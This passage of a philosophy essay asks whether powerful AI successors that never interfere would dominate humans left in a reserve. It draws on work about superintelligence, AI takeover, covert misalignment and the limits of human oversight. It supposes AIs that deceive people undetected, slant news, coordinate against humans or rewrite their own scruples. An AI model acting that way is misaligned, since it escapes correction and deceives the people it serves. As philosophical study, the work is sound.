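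Now suppose the giant has no such daydreams, but the villagers hold a feast every year to thank him for leaving them alone. Gratitude for not using a power counts as submission, so by holding the feast they make themselves his inferiors. There is something servile about the feast, even if Pettit might find it strange that people could lose their standing by being polite. We don't usually thank our neighbours for not robbing us, and if someone did, we would suspect he thought they were entitled to rob him.

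Kolodny's conditions also help with a problem about people who refuse to give up power. The castaway with the only gun seemed to treat his companion badly by refusing her the bolt, though he would never threaten her. He may not welcome his power over her as such, but that is hard to believe unless he has a good reason to refuse something he could so easily give up. The same is true of Livia if she puts off freeing Felix once the law allows it. The gentle giant can't give up his strength, so we can't infer anything from the fact that he still has it.

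Wilson agrees with Kolodny that endorsement is essential to objectionable hierarchy, but thinks relationships of equality also matter in their own right. People are vulnerable to one another and need some assurance that others will not try to subordinate them in future. Being free from hierarchy now doesn't provide this. That seems true of the villagers, who know that the giant doesn't want to rule them but have no agreement or shared history to reassure them. But if they could be certain that he would never change, it isn't clear what further assurance they would need.

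### Power before rank

Pettit also defends the republican view against Kolodny's argument that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer, by etymology and in common usage, to being subordinate to another person, and not just to being exposed to another person's will. Pettit thinks this is "quite wrong". A *dominus* is someone who has a certain power over others. The *dominus* will probably outrank them once everybody knows about the power, but Pettit thinks they will complain mainly of being vulnerable to him.

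Roman towns owned slaves, who did jobs such as looking after the aqueducts. On Kolodny's view a town can't be anyone's superior, yet nobody doubted that these people were slaves, which supports Pettit's claim about the word "slave". Kolodny could answer that they were still beneath the magistrates who gave them orders and beneath every free person in the town. Either way, calling them slaves doesn't explain what was wrong with their position. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, says that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". If there are several sufficient reasons to condemn slavery, both sides can use it as their main example without settling which of them is right.

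Pettit's other reply is that people can be dominated without knowing it, like the worker who learned only years later what her contract allowed. He thinks she couldn't have been subordinate during those years, because subordination requires her to notice something. This reply works better against Pettit's reading of Kolodny than against what Kolodny wrote. On Kolodny's account, the employer could have made her his inferior by secretly relishing the clause in her contract.

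The two theories do have different implications if the employer knew about the clause, thought it was silly and never got round to removing it. Pettit would say that she had been unfree to speak her mind, while Kolodny would say that this unused power had not made her the employer's inferior. If she learned this, she might be alarmed at what a different employer could have done, but that is a concern about risk. It is not obvious that she would have any further grievance about the years when he thought the clause was silly.

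Kolodny calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, safety from invasion and social hierarchy. The worker's reaction fits this quite well. If she was safe and nobody ranked her lower, she seems to have little left to complain about. A republican will reply that she still lacks independence. To see whether that is a separate complaint, we need a case in which people are at one another's mercy but nobody ranks above anybody else.

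### A second gun on the island

In 2018, Andreas Schmidt described a Wild West where everyone is an extremely good shot and whoever shoots first is almost certain to kill the other person. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law punishes the killer. Each person has an unchecked power to kill any other, but nobody has more power than anybody else. If Schmidt is right that they all dominate one another, and if their domination is objectionable in itself, then inequality can't be the whole complaint.

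In Schmidt's example, power is equal but uncontrolled, because a person who has been shot dead can't retaliate. Equal power usually does provide some check, because each side can threaten to retaliate. MacRae notes in *Does domination require unequal power?* that this makes it tempting to think uncontrolled power and unequal power always occur together.

MacRae nonetheless denies that there is domination in the Wild West. He argues that anyone who agrees with Schmidt has to give up a good deal of what theorists usually believe about domination:

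- They can no longer say that domination denies people equal status, or stops them from standing tall and looking others in the eye. They also can't describe it as servitude or mastery.
- Domination no longer picks out what is wrong with the kindly master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society, or the benevolent despot, since subordination seems to be a central part of each case.
- It becomes much harder to maintain that domination is always at least somewhat objectionable.

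MacRae allows that someone could accept Schmidt's view and drastically revise the concept of domination. He also quotes an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination, which called it an unjust "imbalance of power". The 2025 revision refers only to unjust power, a wording compatible with Schmidt's view.

Republicans could resist part of the first point. In a saloon where anybody might shoot, people have reason to laugh at each other's jokes and can't comfortably look each other in the eye, so being equal doesn't protect them from having to ingratiate themselves. But they behave this way because they might be shot, and both Kolodny and defenders of the probability view can object to that danger. Because the danger is real, the Wild West example can't show whether power is objectionable when nobody will use it.

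The island case is a better test. Suppose the man with the gun will certainly never use it against his companion. A second gun washes up on the beach, and he gives it to her, knowing she will never use it against him. Whoever fired first would win, so neither gun protects its owner from the other. On Kolodny's view, the second gun removes her complaint about inferiority, at least as far as guns are concerned. On the probability view, nothing has changed. If Schmidt is right about mutual domination, the second gun has made things worse, because the man still dominates her and she now dominates him.

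She would probably be glad to have the gun, even though it makes her no safer, because she would no longer be the only one who depended on the other's restraint. This supports Kolodny and MacRae, since it suggests that inequality accounted for much of what seemed wrong on the island. A republican might say it would have been better to throw the first gun into the sea, so that neither was at the other's mercy. In real life that would be wiser, because guns go off by accident and people change. But if we suppose that neither of them will ever fire, it is hard to say what they would gain from being unarmed. Friends who share a remote cabin could each smother another in his sleep, and none of them has a complaint about that power if they can all be sure that no one will ever use it.

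The complaint may still be about freedom. MacRae argues only that domination requires unequal power, and he allows that uncontrolled power may be what makes an inequality unjust. A republican could therefore add unequal power to Pettit's definition of domination and still hold that domination makes people unfree. But the companion would then become free by acquiring a gun that gives her no protection and no new choices she would ever want to make. It is easier to understand how the gun could make her the man's equal than how it could make her free.

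## Would AI successors that never interfere dominate a human reserve?

The humans in a reserve live beside AIs that are better than they are at nearly everything, and they have no equivalent of a second gun washing up on the beach to make them equals. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that being kept as pets would be a disaster however kind the owners were.

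### The pets of kind owners

People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every field, have mostly looked for ways to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks they have overlooked the main problem, which is that even a friendly AI could interfere in people's choices at will, and they could not stop it. By Pettit's definition it would dominate them, so they would be unfree.

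One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's own interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A more promising reply is that the AI might ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, as a good civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and citizens who aren't convinced must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it if necessary. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt, in which case only its own wishes would keep it from harming people.

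Pets are a poor example of unused power, though. Even the kindest owner decides what a dog eats, when it goes out and whether it has puppies, so a good part of what we dislike about being a pet is interference. The humans in the reserve are more like deer on a large estate whose owner never goes there, and it is much less obvious that those deer have grounds for complaint.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to whoever feeds them, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how their superiors will react. But people behave this way because they think the machines might interfere, and a defender of the probability view can object to that risk too. If the successors' restraint doesn't depend on what humans do, pandering to them gains nothing. This leaves his further remark that even people who felt no fear would know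 they survived only because the machines allowed it.

He then considers an AI that could never become unfriendly, and admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He says that people would still be subject to its whims, since it could harm them if it wanted to. Two sentences later he says that human freedom would be safe if the AI could not act against human interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. These claims rely on the two accounts of ability that led to different conclusions about the horrified master. If domination requires only that the AI would succeed in interfering if it wanted to, no design of its motives could help. The right design would remove the domination entirely if the AI must also be able to want to interfere.

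Sparrow doubts that anyone will build such an AI. He thinks it unclear whether an AI with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, but are still agents. Sparrow's two better worries are that designers may be unable to impose such limits on a superintelligence, and that an AI with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong.

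He concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should recognise this prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

### Should we want there to be no God?

Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly because the best outcome is good and the worst is unlikely. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people could decide to stay home without considering the odds. Sparrow in effect claims that friendly AI, the supposed best outcome of developing superintelligence, is like that hijacking.

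To test this, Luck replaces the AI with God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control or overthrow it. Luck deliberately keeps his conception of God minimal, leaving open that God has never intervened in the world and never will. If we should not want anything to dominate us, it seems to follow that we should not want God to exist. Luck expects this conclusion to surprise republicans, and argues that anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

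A republican could accept the conclusion, which is hardly stranger than calling the villagers below the gentle giant's cave enslaved. The comparison with God also has a weakness, because Luck describes a perfectly good God as unable to hold an immoral desire. Someone who welcomes such a God may be relying on this inability, and can consistently dread an AI that has merely been kind so far. Luck's other example avoids this difficulty. It is an alien civilisation far more powerful than ours and so benevolent that it would interfere only when this was right. He thinks it would be egregiously human-centred to wish that no such civilisation existed anywhere.

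Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which a friendly AI helps humans transform themselves, and they become decadent, then fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or soon will. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as we can be while someone can still interfere when that is right.

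This argument is convincing about guardians who would step in. It is much weaker about successors that would never interfere whatever humans did, because they would also have let the attack on the aliens happen. If the successors would have stopped it, they have left humans alone only because humans have not yet tried anything so terrible. They are then like the master who would act only if his slave took up with gladiators, and both sides can agree that the humans are unfree to start that war. But being unfree to exterminate the neighbours is no great loss, and people accept the same restriction from ordinary criminal law.

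A republican will add that the law restrains people without dominating them, provided they share control of it. That solution is harder to apply here because an AI that answered only to humans would not stop them if they were united in wanting a war. The aliens would need to share control of it too.

Luck supports his view with the example of raising children. He quotes the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that nobody could remove parents' power to act with impunity against their children's interests without sacrificing more important things, including adequate care and intimacy. She thinks parents should therefore keep some dominating power, but within the "least dominating" arrangement for raising children. Luck grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Another difference is that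 children grow up, whereas nobody expects the humans in a reserve to come of age and take over from the successors.

Luck does not deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and make us less free. He thinks this would not be bad if the AI were the right kind of agent, but he isn't confident that it would be. Sparrow allows that some benefits might be worth the loss of freedom, so the two disagree mainly about the value of a freedom that nobody ever infringes.

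### Four reserves

A reserve's border could make the humans unfree, apart from the question of unused power. Pettit says a state has "corralling" power if it can keep people inside its territory against their will. He doesn't think a state straightforwardly dominates outsiders by refusing to let them in. But if the successors own everything beyond the reserve, refusing to let humans in anywhere is the same as refusing to let them out. Successors that would turn back every departing ship are holding the humans prisoner, even if no ship has ever tried to leave. To set this problem aside, suppose that humans may go where they like.

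The successors' restraint could still have at least four explanations, and the verdicts depend on which is true.

| Why the successors never interfere | Republican | Probability view | Kolodny | Who may have wronged the humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have goodwill, which could change | Dominated | Almost wholly free, if the goodwill is firm | Perhaps inferior | The makers, and successors that refuse to give up the power |
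| They are unable to want to | Free, on the stricter account of ability | Free | Perhaps inferior, because of the successors' power elsewhere | Probably nobody |
| They could do it only by combining, and don't want to | Dominated, if they could organise at once | Depends on whether they would change their minds together | Perhaps inferior to each successor, but not to the group | As with goodwill |
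| Something outside them would stop them | Free, if the humans control the check | Depends on how well the check works | Perhaps inferior, but less objectionably | Whoever weakens the check |

Kolodny's verdict is uncertain throughout, partly because he thinks only natural persons can be superiors and it isn't clear whether this rules out AIs. He seems to have in mind excluding companies and states, and an AI with a name, acquaintances and a low opinion of humans would be much easier to look up to or resent than a company. If his restriction does exclude AIs, the humans have no superiors, since no people control the successors.

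If AIs can be superiors, it matters whether they welcome their power over the reserve and whether the humans fear them or thank them for not using it. The factors that usually temper such power are missing, because the successors' power is permanent and covers everything. Kolodny also objects to differences in power over third parties. Even if the successors had no power over the reserve, they would decide what happens in the rest of the cosmos and the humans wouldn't. But he holds that one party can be another's superior only if they have dealings with each other, so successors that kept entirely to themselves might not be anyone's superiors.

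### How long is "never"?

On the republican view, successors with goodwill dominate the humans because they could interfere in any of the basic liberties if they changed their minds. On the probability view, whether they dominate depends on how likely they are to interfere. By stipulation they reliably never interfere, but successors who are very unlikely to interfere in any given year could still be likely to do so eventually, since they may live for ever.

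Suppose the successors have a one-in-a-million chance of interfering each year. The chance that they interfere at least once within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. This is 0.004% over forty years (about as long as a Roman might own a slave), 0.1% over a thousand years, and about 63% over a million years. A slave owner with the same yearly chance of interfering would almost certainly never interfere, but successors with the same character would probably do so eventually because they would hold power for so much longer.

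It is not obvious what a defender of the probability view should conclude. Someone who lives in the reserve for a hundred years has a one in ten thousand chance of seeing the successors interfere, whichever century she is born in. Each inhabitant is therefore almost entirely free in this respect, but the community will more likely than not lose its independence within a million years. Anyone deciding whether to set up the reserve should care about that risk to the community, even if no inhabitant has much reason to worry about it.

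The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of interference staying constant. If it halved every thousand years, the total chance would stay below 0.2% however long the reserve lasted. The uncertainty may instead be about what the successors are like. If we are 99% sure that they will never interfere, but there is a 1% chance that they have a one in a thousand chance of interfering each year, the chance of interference within a million years is about 1%, and nearly all of the danger comes in the first few thousand years. Successors that decide anew each year whether to interfere are therefore much more dangerous in the long run than successors whose character is settled but slightly uncertain to us.

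The chance could also rise if the successors ran short of something the reserve had plenty of, such as sunlight or metal. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that sufficiently advanced AIs might have little reason to seek power over humans, because they would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. That might keep a reserve safe for a long time without any goodwill, but it would give the humans no protection in such a shortage.

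Nobody can yet measure an AI's dispositions with anything like this precision. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. The report's stated limitations include that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may realise more often than the company believes that they are being tested. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it was not an independent test of the models. Anthropic's case also rests partly on the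 claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which nobody could say of the successors.

### Successors that can't want to interfere

If the successors cannot want to interfere and nobody can change this, then nobody has power over the reserve on the stricter account of ability. Republicans should then call the humans free, and they are also free on the probability view.

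The successors' incapacity would have to be even broader than that of the horrified master, who can't bring himself to beat anyone. Unlike him, an AI might be able to rewrite its own character or build another AI that lacks its scruples, and either ability would give it an indirect way to interfere. The successors would therefore have to be incapable of taking these steps, even for reasons that had nothing to do with humans. Their incapacity would also have to outlast the makers' access to the machines, because anyone who could restore the successors' ability to interfere could threaten the humans with it.

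Sparrow's worry about fixed motives is less serious here than for an AI meant to look after people, because successors that only have to leave humans alone don't need a correct theory of what is good for humans. They do need a fixed idea of what interference is, and humans may come to disagree with it. For example, the successors might offer a cure for ageing on condition that the humans close their parliament, and regard this as an ordinary offer. Pettit would treat it like a penalty if nobody could refuse it.

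Under this arrangement, the successors couldn't help in an emergency that required force. If most humans in the reserve enslaved the rest, the successors would be as useless as the AI in Luck's first future. Republicans should mind this, because people can dominate one another without AIs. They may still prefer this arrangement to a guardian they can't control, but only if they expect the humans' own laws to work.

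### Successors that would have to combine

Suppose there are a hundred successors, and at least sixty would have to act together to override the humans. None of them wants to. Bales notes that a group of AIs might develop institutions that limit its members' power over humans, for instance if some members cared about human flourishing and others didn't. Humans might also form alliances with some AIs against others.

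Republicans can say, as they did about the jogger in the park, that a group dominates nobody until its members can act as a team. Pettit also distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only follow plans they already have. Drivers can work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they can't work together to attack cyclists, because they have no plan for doing that.

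Unlike drivers, AIs that can exchange detailed proposals in a fraction of a second might become a team almost at once if sixty of them wanted to interfere. The second it would take them to organise would be a strange reason to call the humans free. The humans are better protected if any successor that proposed interfering would meet resistance from the others. But then, like the friend in the cabin, they depend on the decency of the group as a whole, and republicans don't think that is enough for freedom.

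On the probability view, the number of successors matters less than how similar they are. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of turning against humans in a given year, the chance that sixty would turn in the same year would be negligible. But if all hundred were copies of one system, whatever turned one against humans would probably turn the rest. The chance could then be close to one in a thousand, leaving the humans hardly any safer than with a single successor.

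### Can anyone check a much more capable party?

The republican's best hope seems to be an outside check on the successors. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to artificial intelligence, uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the reciprocal power that free people have over those who govern them. People can hope to gain antipower over a technology company by electing a legislature that regulates it. It is less clear what would give the humans in a reserve antipower over the successors.

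Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that our theories of how to control powerful institutions assume that the controllers are roughly as clever as the institutions. His main example of successful control is a central bank. Its reasoning may be obscure, but it still has to answer legislators' questions, and they can replace its governor. These checks are independent, so one can make up for another. But they all require legislators and their advisers to be able to judge for themselves how well the bank is doing. If the bank were too capable for them to judge, all the checks would fail together.

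Rost applies this to a superintelligence with a limited role in government, a constitution that lets humans override it, and a mandate that they must regularly renew. Even assuming that it is trying to do its job, he finds that it would dominate people, because a legal right to override it doesn't protect them if they can't do so in practice. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming an institution, but here the power comes from the gap in ability, which no reform would close. He thinks the problem calls for new theory rather than better institutional design.

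Rost considers four ways in which a superintelligence might come to accept correction. It might value accepting it, or conclude that keeping people's trust serves its purposes. Its design might make the constraints impossible to evade, or it might be too weak to evade them. An AI that accepts correction because of its values or its reasoning is still restrained only by its own will, and one that is too weak lacks the abilities we have been assuming. So a real external check would have to be a barrier that no amount of cleverness could get past, and Rost says nobody has demonstrated one for systems at this level.

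The humans in the reserve do have an easier task than Rost's legislators. They only have to judge whether the successors have interfered, not whether a complicated policy is wise, and everyone would notice if the successors dismantled the moon. But interference also includes misrepresenting people's options. Successors that slanted the news before an election, or slightly exaggerated the dangers of leaving the reserve, might never be found out. The humans may therefore be unable to tell whether the successors have left their power unused or have interfered very skilfully.

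Misrepresentation also threatens any check that humans have to operate. A child who holds the only key to a room can keep a professor out, however clever the professor is, until he talks her into handing it over. A check that needs no operator, such as distance, would be safer. Successors a thousand light years away couldn't arrive for at least a thousand years. But distance would protect only people who die before the successors could arrive, and only from interference that can't be done by radio.

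Rost suggests that several AIs with different aims might check one another. That could make interference much less likely, but the humans would depend on those AIs just as the castaway's companion depended on the doctor who drugged his water. Republicans who think the humans must control the check themselves would have to say that this only gives the humans more masters.

### What the makers owe

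The successors didn't choose to be so powerful, any more than Livia chose to own Felix. But if only goodwill restrains them, they might be able to make themselves incapable of wanting to interfere, whereas the gentle giant couldn't make himself smaller. If the humans asked them to do this and they would lose little by it, refusing would be like keeping the rifle's bolt. The successors might reply that they want to be able to prevent a massacre, which is a much better reason than liking to own a working rifle.

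The makers chose to create the power, so they are more like Livia's uncle. In any realistic case they also risked other people's lives, because they couldn't know how the successors would turn out. On the probability view, they thereby wronged the people they endangered, unless the risk was small or the benefits justified it. They might argue that somebody else would have built the successors anyway, and Sparrow finds that many people who write about superintelligence believe that whatever can be invented will be. If one company could have changed nothing by stopping, it is somewhat like the Czech grocer with a slogan in his window. But if a few companies and governments could have stopped together, they are collectively more like a legislature that declined to abolish slavery.

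Makers who somehow knew that the successors would never interfere are harder to accuse. They put nobody in danger, so any complaint must be about domination or inferiority. People alive at the time could object that the makers gave away humanity's position without asking them. Those born in the reserve centuries later never held that position, and most of them would not have existed if history had gone differently, so they can't easily say that the makers left them worse off. They might still say that nobody should be born into another party's power. Whether that is a grave wrong depends on whether power certain to go unused takes away anything of great value, and the examples of the island and the giant's village gave us little reason to think it does.

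Gheaus's standard for parents helps here because it doesn't require an answer to that question. Even if some domination was worth accepting for what the successors could do, the makers ought to have chosen the least dominating arrangement that would secure that benefit. If they could have built successors that were unable to want to interfere, or left the humans an effective check, and relied on goodwill only because it was quicker, the humans have a reasonable complaint even if the successors have never interfered.

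Once the makers are dead, the humans may have nobody to complain to except the successors, who would be the only ones able to put things right. The humans could ask them to give up the power to interfere, and the successors might agree, but the humans probably couldn't check that they had done it.
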